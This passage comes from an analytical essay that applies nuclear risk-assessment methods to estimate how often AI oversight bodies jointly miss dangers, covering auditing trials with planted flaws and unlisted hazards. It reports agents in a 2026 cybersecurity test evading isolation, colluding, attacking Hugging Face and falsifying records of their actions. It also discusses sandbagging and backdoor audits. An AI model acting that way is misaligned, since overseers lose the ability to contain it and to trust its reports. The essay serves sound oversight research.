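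How researchers plant a flaw also affects how often it is found. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained in one way and 22.2% for models trained in another, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, the agent was less successful with nine of the 12 additional tools than with chat alone. A trial that planted every flaw in the same way could therefore give a very misleading joint miss rate.

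Planting a flaw can have side effects too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models sometimes continued a conversation by writing the user's next message. An error in the training data had caused this, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, an auditor might have recognised the altered models by this side effect alone. In the second steel round robin, one assembly similarly had many small stray defects near the intended ones.

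A more realistic option would be to use flaws that arose by accident. When a developer finds a serious flaw during its own testing, it could give the uncorrected model to outside auditors who haven't heard about it. But all of these flaws would be ones somebody had managed to find, so the auditors' measured joint miss rate would probably still be lower than the true rate.

Auditors may also tailor their methods to the trial. In the reactor-vessel exams, at least 70% of the flaws near the inner surface must be cracks, because the exams concentrate on damage that develops in service. Sullivan and Anderson report that inspection methods designed to pass these exams may be less sensitive to small manufacturing flaws than some older methods. An older inspection of one reactor vessel recorded 19 possible flaws near the inner surface, whereas inspections of 13 other vessels, using methods that had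 passed the exams, recorded at most ten each. Differences between the vessels could explain this, so the evidence is only suggestive. Organisers of AI trials could reduce the problem by regularly changing the kinds of flaw and keeping the next set secret. The models from *AuditBench* and the sandbagging game are public, which helps research but makes them unsuitable for future blind trials.

People may work harder when they know they are being tested, even if the flaws are realistic. To measure ordinary performance, a developer could include a flawed model among those it normally sends for assessment. The outside bodies would have to agree to this beforehand without knowing when it would happen, and the organisers would have to reveal the flaw before anyone acted on the verdict.

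### Who could run the trials

Developers have the models and the expertise to plant flaws, but they have an interest in their own auditors doing well. A government institute is more independent of the companies. The UK AI Security Institute has organised one such exercise, but it is itself an oversight body, so someone else would have to prepare the flaws when it takes part.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and to publish the results. Such a body could require accredited auditors to take part in blind trials. Any measurement of the joint miss rate should also include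 developers' safety teams and regulators, which would need a separate arrangement.

The steel trials provide two models for controlling a trial of AI auditors. The NEA and the European Commission sponsored the second round robin, a Commission laboratory ran it, and representatives of the 15 countries guided it. The countries contributed test plates, inspection teams and expertise, so no single company or regulator controlled the results. The industry kept control of the American exams. EPRI kept the database secure, and Sullivan and Anderson noted in 2014 that NRC staff could not review it. An AI trial run that way could qualify individual auditors, but outsiders could not check how often the auditors had all missed the same flaw.

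## Hazards that no body has listed

Trials with planted flaws measure how well oversight bodies find the kinds of flaw that the organisers thought to plant. A danger that nobody has thought of won't be in the trial, and no oversight body will look for it in a real model either. US nuclear guidance treats such gaps as a separate kind of uncertainty.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge into three kinds.

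- **Parameter uncertainty** concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as a body's miss rate or the beta factor.
- **Model uncertainty** arises when several ways of modelling something are available and none is clearly the most correct. The beta-factor example and the example with hard dangers both have four bodies that each miss 0.2 of dangers, but the first gives a joint miss rate of 0.060 and the second 0.082.
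- **Completeness uncertainty** comes from hazards and failure routes that the analysis leaves out.

Analysts usually handle parameter uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a range of values for each number. When several numbers come from the same data, an error in the data affects them all. Suppose four independent bodies share a single estimated miss rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Their expected joint miss rate is the average of 0.1⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 0.0041, which is about two and a half times the 0.0016 calculated from the average miss rate of 0.2. For model uncertainty, analysts try the credible alternative models and check whether the decision would change.

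Completeness uncertainty is harder to handle because some omissions are known and others are not. Analysts may know, for example, that a plant has no earthquake analysis. Drouin and colleagues also mention ageing and organisational factors, which plant assessments typically leave out because there is no agreed way to model them. Leaving out organisational factors would be a much larger omission in AI oversight, where the parts of the system are organisations.

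An analyst can set an upper limit on the effect of a known omission by assuming the worst credible outcome, but cannot do this for a danger that nobody has named. Suppose none of the four bodies tests for a particular danger, which makes up at most 2% of all dangers. If the bodies miss every case of it and jointly miss 6% of the rest, the joint miss rate is at most 7.9%.

### An unlisted danger as a common cause

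If no body looks for a danger, they all miss it for the same reason. An unlisted danger is therefore a common cause that defeats the whole group, and the coupling factor is a shared idea of what to look for. Let u be the share of dangers that are on nobody's list. Then

joint miss rate = u + (1 − u) × modelled rate

where the modelled rate is the joint miss rate for listed dangers. The formula assumes that nobody comes across an unlisted danger by chance. The table uses an invented u of 0.05.

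| Modelled rate | Joint miss rate | Share of joint misses that are unlisted dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (beta-factor example) | 0.107 | 47% |
| 0.03 | 0.079 | 64% |
| 0.0016 (independent bodies) | 0.052 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.050 | 100% |

Better testing of listed hazards cannot bring the joint miss rate below 0.05, because every body misses the hazards that none has listed. Halving the modelled miss rate for listed hazards from 0.06 to 0.03 reduces the joint rate by only 27%. The most impressive-looking estimate, 0.0016, would be too low by a factor of 32.

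Each body's own miss rate is also higher than a trial would show, at 0.24 instead of 0.2.

If only one body has listed a hazard, the hazard counts towards the modelled rate rather than u, and every other body has a miss rate of 1 for it.

### What nuclear analysts foresaw

The nuclear industry has had half a century to discover what its first full risk assessment missed. Fault trees depend on what NRC historian Tom Wellock calls "imaginative engineers" to identify the important malfunctions before any of them causes a meltdown.

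The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 anticipated the general type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island four years later. According to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary* (1979), written by staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the study discussed a relief valve that fails to close and estimated how likely this was. The study also said that emergency cooling would normally start and that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown. At Three Mile Island the valve stuck open, but the operators turned the emergency cooling off. According to the NRC's history of the study, it had not identified a sequence in which operators misread a meter and shut down pumps they needed. The study had examined only two reactors, neither of the same design as the one at Three Mile Island.

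Listing a hazard did not mean that anyone prepared for it. Nobody disputed the study's finding that small leaks of coolant contributed more to risk than large ones, but the staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators and industry still concentrated on large ones. The regulators had assumed that safety systems designed for a large leak would also cope with a small one. But a large leak lowers the pressure in the reactor and requires pumps that move a lot of water at low pressure, whereas a small leak leaves the pressure high and requires different pumps. Preparing for the worst accident is therefore not always enough, because a smaller one may need a different defence.

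The study gave too little attention to other hazards. The Lewis review criticised its treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, and noted that it considered only reactors running at full power. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, so a single cause damaged power, control and instruments together. Analysts then added an estimate for a similar fire to an appendix of the study.

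Engineers at Fukushima Daiichi had listed tsunamis as a hazard but underestimated how high one could be. The 2011 tsunami was far higher than the plant's defences could stop, and the flood disabled most of the emergency generators. The shared belief in Japan that the plants were safe made people less likely to challenge such an estimate.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, concluded about 40 years later that the WASH-1400 study had missed no important accident sequence. His conclusion is defensible if "sequence" means an event such as a small coolant leak, but not if it includes the operators' actions. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online essay on whether people can plan ahead for AI, observes that the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few prominent ones, so after an accident a reader can usually find one that fits.

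#### Predicted and observed accident rates

A seemingly simpler test of completeness is to compare the number of accidents with the number predicted. The accident at Three Mile Island happened after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. The President's Commission staff calculated that the WASH-1400 study's best estimates gave a 13% chance of an accident by then, and its upper estimates an 80% chance. They concluded that the accident was within the study's bounds. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, from the Los Alamos laboratory, also found the accident consistent with the study's estimate.

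This is weak support, because one accident is consistent with many estimates. If accidents happen at a constant rate, a first accident after 400 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one in about 110 reactor-years to one in about 16,000.

More accidents narrow the range but don't end the disagreement. Critics who compare predicted with observed core-damage rates can argue that the predictions are too low, and defenders can reply that the comparison mixes reactor designs or counts accidents whose causes engineers have since removed. Even an agreed total would not show whether the list was incomplete. An observed joint miss rate of 0.107 could mean that 5% of dangers were unlisted and the bodies missed 6% of the rest, or that every danger was listed and the bodies were worse at finding them than the analyst thought. Distinguishing these explanations requires investigating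 each case and checking whether the danger was on the list beforehand.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 allows such a comparison for AI. On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

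The agents reached some goals together that they could not have reached alone. A body that tested one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated what the group could do, even if it had repeated the test many times with each agent fully isolated.

At least two works published before July came close to naming this hazard. Dung and Mai include collusion between AI systems among their seven conditions, but they apply it to techniques in which one AI system trains or argues against another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* considers rogue deployments, a term that covers much of what happened in July but is not specific to separate runs of a test finding each other.

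| Level of detail | Three Mile Island | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| General type | Small leak of coolant: foreseen | Collusion between AI systems: foreseen |
| More specific | A relief valve sticks open and operators must act: foreseen | Agents run inside a company without permission: foreseen |
| What happened | Operators turn off the pumps they need: not identified | Isolated test runs coordinate: not named in either work |

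Other lists may have been more specific. To find out, someone would have to search developers' safety frameworks and government institutes' threat lists as they stood before 8 July, using a rule for what counts as a match. The choice of rule matters because u would be close to zero if "loss of control" covered every incident of this kind, and close to one if an entry had to describe the exact events. The most useful rule is probably to count an entry if it would have led a body to run a check that could reveal the danger. A general warning about collusion would then count only if it would have led someone to check whether separate runs could communicate.

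*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) provides further evidence in one investigator's account of five things she had been wrong about. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. She had also expected the agents to be stealing answers, but most of those that joined the attack wanted to learn how their work would be scored. She did not foresee how much the agents communicated, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or their efforts to falsify records of their actions. Six months earlier, the typical cases on public record had involved single agents.

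If a specialist in AI risk was this surprised, many oversight bodies probably were too. But her account describes what she expected to find in one incident, and she might still have included the hazard in a list of possible ones. OpenAI may also have had earlier warning, since the investigation excluded earlier incidents during training.

The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An analyst who estimates miss rates from such transcripts normally assumes that the transcripts show what the agents did, and may never have listed falsification as a hazard.

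### Partial remedies

#### Searching without a fixed list

Some searches start with the AI system rather than with known hazards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, which begins with four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Analysts examine how these aspects interact and how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. They then trace possible routes between the system and the harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm.

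A structured search could reveal dangers missing from lists of familiar scenarios. It might have revealed the coordination between agents if the analysts had treated the whole set of test runs as the system, but not if they had examined one agent at a time. It can still miss hazards outside its categories.

Monitoring for anything unusual requires even less foresight. The UK AI Security Institute noticed its own incident in July because of unusual data transfers, and staff can investigate such transfers without having predicted why a model would make them. If methods like these caught one unlisted hazard in five, the joint miss rate in the example would fall from 0.107 to 0.097. But nobody can check that fraction without knowing how many unlisted hazards there are. A search may stop finding new hazards because few remain or because the searchers have run out of ideas.

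#### Lists drawn up separately

Several bodies could each list hazards before reading the others' lists, then combine them into one at least as complete as any single list. The overlap between lists also allows a capture–recapture estimate of how many hazards are missing, but this estimate is too low if the bodies share blind spots, as it is for flaws. The estimate also counts kinds of hazard, whereas u is a share of dangers, and one missing kind could account for half of all dangers or almost none.

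The length of a list doesn't show how many distinct hazards it covers, because entries can overlap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes many such overlaps in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. It also observes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. This makes assessments hard to compare, but it also lets oversight bodies use different lists. A compulsory common list would ensure that every body checked for the hazards on it, but might encourage them all to look no further. Regulators could avoid this by requiring each body to add hazards of its own.

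#### Margins

Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. A safety margin is the difference between the estimated risk and the highest risk a decision-maker would accept. NRC staff ask for more justification as an estimate gets closer to that limit.

For oversight bodies, an analyst can calculate how large u could be before the joint miss rate exceeded the limit. If the limit is 0.10 and the modelled rate is 0.06, u can be as high as 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%. If the modelled rate is 0.02, u can be as high as 8.2%. These figures are how incomplete the hazard list can be without changing the decision, but the true u could be larger.

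#### Limits on exposure

A small first release or restricted access can limit the harm even from a danger that nobody has named. Early monitoring then gives the developer a chance to correct the problem before more people are exposed. Limiting the release in this way is the only one of the four remedies that works without anyone finding the danger first.

But whoever designs the limit has to imagine how it could fail. OpenAI used isolation to limit what each of its agents could do, and the agents got around it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A limit on how many agents ran at once would have restricted the group's size even if isolation failed.

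### Why incident records do not reveal u

An analyst might estimate u by checking which past dangers were on a list before anyone found them, but the result depends heavily on which dangers are in the record. In the example, 50 of every 1,000 dangers are unlisted. The bodies catch 893 of the 950 listed ones and miss the other 57.

| Record used | Dangers in it | Unlisted | Apparent u |
|---|---|---|---|
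| Dangers that a body caught | 893 | 0 | 0% |
| Dangers that every body missed | 107 | 50 | 47% |
| All dangers | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Oversight bodies mostly find the hazards they look for, so their own records make their hazard lists seem complete. Accident records make the lists seem far less complete than they are, because the bodies have already removed most of the listed hazards. Combining the two kinds of record gives an accurate estimate of how complete the lists are only if every missed hazard eventually comes to light. By then the bodies will have added those hazards to their lists, and newer models may have introduced others, so the estimate will be out of date.

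## Numerical estimates or qualitative judgement

A regulator has to decide whether oversight is good enough, even though every estimate of the joint miss rate leaves something out. Nuclear engineers have long disagreed about how much such decisions should depend on calculated risk.

### Structuralists and rationalists

In 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's expert advisers, sent the NRC's chairman a letter titled *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. In a paper attached to the letter, J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Thomas Kress and Dana Powers named the two sides.

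For each barrier, structuralists ask what would happen if it failed, and they add layers accordingly. They require a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely anyone is to need them. Rationalists set a numerical limit on risk, use PRA to check that the design meets it, and then add layers to cover what the analysis leaves uncertain. A rationalist could conceivably approve a reactor with no containment building if the estimated risk of a large release were low enough.

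In AI oversight, a structuralist might require an outside test and a limited first release for every frontier model, however well it did in the developer's own tests. A rationalist would set a limit on the joint miss rate, estimate the rate, and require extra checks where the estimate was least certain.

The advisers were worried about arbitrary appeals to defence in depth, which had held up changes that risk analysis seemed to support, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. Structuralist reasoning had also missed some significant accident sequences that PRA later revealed. But PRA's own estimates of fires in critical places relied heavily on judgement, and its fire analyses left out the effects of smoke.

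Sorensen and his co-authors therefore suggested a compromise in which regulators would keep the structuralist approach for the main lines of defence and use the rationalist approach for the details within them. Where PRA was weak, as with smoke, regulators would prescribe protection. The four expected rationalism to provide the stronger foundation eventually, once PRA could deal adequately with most of what mattered. AI oversight is much further from that point than reactors were in 1999, so it should rely more on the structuralist part of the compromise.

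Neither approach includes a reliable way to tell when there are enough layers. The committee partly addressed this by limiting the uncertainty as well as the risk, and by accepting more uncertainty when the estimate is well below the risk limit. Suppose the limit on the joint miss rate is 0.10. An estimate of 0.02 that could plausibly be as high as 0.08 might pass, while an estimate of 0.06 that could be as high as 0.15 would require another layer.

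### How regulators combine the two

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies both numerical estimates and qualitative judgement to changes in a plant's licence. The plant's owner estimates how the change would affect risk, but must also show that the change is consistent with defence in depth, even if the estimate is favourable. The NRC also refers owners to its common-cause manual for coupling factors and the defences against them.

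In 2018 the NRC made its guidance on defence in depth more detailed, with seven items to evaluate. The industry's trade body thought that calling them "factors" might be too prescriptive, and the NRC agreed to change the label. The trade body also pointed out that in 2016 the agency's commissioners had decided against formal criteria for how much defence in depth is adequate, a question that still depends on judgement.

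By long-standing convention, British designers do not normally claim better than about one failure in 100,000 demands for a redundant system of identical components, however many it has, because a common cause could defeat them all. Three identical pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a billion demands if their failures were independent, but the designer would still not normally claim better than about one in 100,000. A designer who needs a better figure has to add a different kind of system. For computer-based safety systems, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers traditional reliability assessment unsuitable because the technology is so complex, and expects several separate lines of argument instead.

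A similar limit for AI oversight would prevent an analyst from multiplying four testers' miss rates of 0.2 and claiming a joint miss rate of 0.0016. If the lowest permitted claim were 0.05, a developer who needed a lower figure would have to add another kind of protection, such as restricting exposure, because a fifth tester would not lower the permitted claim. The limit would work even if the analyst had overlooked a shared cause. But the British figure reflects long experience with equipment, and nobody has comparable experience with oversight bodies, so 0.05 or any other limit would be a policy choice.

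### The dispute over published figures

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that calculated accident rates give false assurance because courts, governments and the public treat them as established facts. Their main example is Westinghouse's estimate that the core of its AP1000 reactor would melt once in about 2.4 million years of operation. No reactor type will run for long enough to test such a figure, so engineers must infer it from component tests, models and theories. Most engineering can tolerate imperfect models because users soon notice when a product doesn't work. But a claim of one failure in millions of years requires the models to be almost perfect, and an error in them may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

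The AP1000's approval also shows how much judgement can lie behind such a figure. John Ma, a structural engineer at the NRC, formally objected to the design of the building that shields the reactor. One type of prefabricated module, which made up about 60% of the walls, had failed a test and was more brittle than the agreed code allowed. Westinghouse lacked the facilities for another of the code's tests, so it used computer models instead. The NRC replied that the code was not written for such modules and was not mandatory, and that the modelling had conservative margins. Downer and Ramana conclude that the agency settled the dispute through its procedures, because evidence and logic alone could not have resolved it.

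They are most concerned about governments relying on these figures. They report that US emergency plans prepare for minor radiation leaks but not for more serious accidents. A structuralist would object strongly, because reliance on the estimate has removed a layer of protection that people would need if the estimate were wrong.

Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, had answered several similar criticisms 17 years earlier. He wrote that responsible organisations make "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" decisions, and that traditional safety requirements remain largely in place. The uncertainties exist whether or not anyone calculates a risk. Calculation can also make people less complacent. Experts had thought severe core damage extremely unlikely until the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated one event in 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. An assessment of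 the space shuttle's auxiliary power units found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the estimated probability of losing the crew or vehicle. Two of these were missing from an earlier list of 106 critical items.

Apostolakis also acknowledged that PRA deals badly with operators' mistakes during accidents and with software failures, and that it may never include safety culture. Leaving out safety culture would be a larger omission in AI oversight.

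His defence depends on independent experts reviewing each assessment. Rob Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, and his co-authors object that telling good assessments from bad ones is a poorly understood skill. In *My Favorite Complaints* (2003), slides for an NRC conference, Apostolakis complained that treating PRA as only one input to a decision had made the analysis less rigorous and more subjective.

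The two sides agree about more than they seem to. Downer and Ramana report that the NRC's leading experts privately prefer to describe PRA as a way to compare designs, and they credit Apostolakis with unusual candour about its limits. The two sides disagree mostly about what happens when people outside the field use the figures. In 2013, for example, an appeals court ruled that the state of Vermont could not overrule the NRC's judgement that an ageing reactor was safe. Downer and Ramana are more convincing about figures used in public, while Apostolakis is more convincing about analysis that specialists use to find weak points.

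A published joint miss rate for AI oversight could easily mislead in the same way. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the four bodies in the running example are independent, and thinks that otherwise they are completely dependent. The expected joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.021, which is 13 times the 0.0016 the analyst would publish by reporting only the more likely model.

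### What the AI frameworks quantify

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* aims to estimate absolute risk without the false precision of the AP1000 estimates. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each of which might cover a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

These estimates concern harm from an AI system, not the joint miss rate of the bodies that check it. An assessor who used the bodies' verdicts as evidence would still have to judge how much those verdicts depend on one another. Broad bands don't remove this problem, because the joint miss rate of four bodies can vary by a factor of 125, or more than two bands. The framework also combines evidence from other methods, such as benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). If two clean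 results came from the same faulty benchmark, an assessor who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk.

PRA may suit oversight bodies better than it suits AI models in one respect. The framework's developers point out that engineers cannot easily divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Oversight bodies are already separate parts, and an analyst can list much of what each one relies on.

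*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, compares two proposals for quantifying how AI systems could cause harm. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios, and the other uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. The paper concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control. It aims to clarify open questions rather than model any risk completely, so it does not estimate how often oversight bodies miss the same dangers.

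The workshop paper also leaves open who should build and validate risk models. If a developer built the model and every outside body used it to decide what to test, the model would be a new coupling factor, and a mistake in it could lead them all to miss the same danger.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have long had to write them, and AI researchers have begun to adapt them. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has published sketches of arguments for more capable models. A safety case may include probabilities but doesn't have to, and it covers dependence between checkers only if it includes a claim about that dependence.

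The arguments within a safety case can also fail together. Suppose a case relies on two arguments, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both assume that the model did its best in tests, and there is a 5% chance that it did not, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. Reviewers could at least notice the shared assumption in a written argument, which they could not do from the 1% figure alone.

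### Using numbers to rank options

An analyst could instead use the numbers only to compare options, without claiming to know the risk. N. Prasad Kadambi, who worked at the NRC for 26 years, recommends this in Nuclear Engineering International. He warns that a PRA of a complex plant has so many adjustable parts that an analyst can get almost any desired answer, but he says comparisons between options are much more reliable. An error that affects two options equally may not change which one looks better.

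Suppose three oversight bodies each miss 20% of dangers, and a government can afford either to add a fourth similar body or to halve β for the existing three, perhaps by giving them different benchmarks and sources of evidence. The table uses the beta-factor formula and keeps each body's miss rate at 20%.

| β now | Joint miss rate now | With a fourth body | With β halved | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
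| 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.053 | Halve β |
| 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.035 | Halve β |
| 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.017 | Halve β |
| 0.06 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.013 | About equal |
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Add a fourth body |

At a β of 0.3, the shared cause accounts for 96% of joint misses, and a fourth body can reduce only the other 4%. Bäckström and colleagues call this kind of percentage, the fractional contribution, a suitable way to compare design options.

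To choose between the two options, the government needs to know only whether β is above or below about 0.06. That takes far less evidence than a precise estimate. If investigators traced ten misses by one body and found that three had a cause that also made the other bodies miss, β would probably be above 0.06, because three or more shared misses in ten would occur less than 2% of the time if β were 0.06.

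The dividing line depends on the miss rate. It is a β of about 0.02 if each body misses 10% of dangers, and about 0.18 if each misses 40%. If β is 0.3, halving it is the better option in all these cases.

#### Where the ranking can mislead

The table assumes that a shared cause defeats every body. In the earlier Multiple Greek Letter example, which also had a β of 0.3, many shared causes defeated only some of the bodies. In that case, adding a fourth body reduces the joint miss rate from 0.030 to 0.020, and halving β reduces it to about 0.019, so the two options are almost equally effective.

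Making the bodies more different still looks better than adding another similar one when they miss the same dangers because some dangers are hard for everyone. In the earlier example with hard dangers, three similar bodies together miss 0.092 of dangers, and adding a fourth lowers this to 0.082. If one of the three instead changed its methods and missed only half of the hard dangers, the three would together miss 0.052, even if that body missed more of the other dangers and its overall miss rate stayed at 0.2.

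Cost can change which option is better. At a β of 0.1, halving β prevents about 1.9 times as many joint misses as adding a fourth body, but if halving β costs three times as much, the fourth body prevents more joint misses for the money. At a β of 0.3, adding any number of similar bodies prevents fewer joint misses than halving β, because their joint miss rate cannot fall below 0.06. The government might still find it much harder to halve β than to pay for another body, since nobody has shown how much changing benchmarks or evidence would lower β.

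A strategic actor can undo either improvement, so an analyst should compare the options again, assuming that somebody is trying to hide the danger.

The comparison may omit the best option because some hazards are unlisted. Suppose β is 0.06 and 5% of hazards are on nobody's list. Either adding a fourth body or halving β would leave a joint miss rate of about 0.063. With the same three bodies, identifying half of that 5% and checking for those hazards as well as for the rest would lower the rate to about 0.043.
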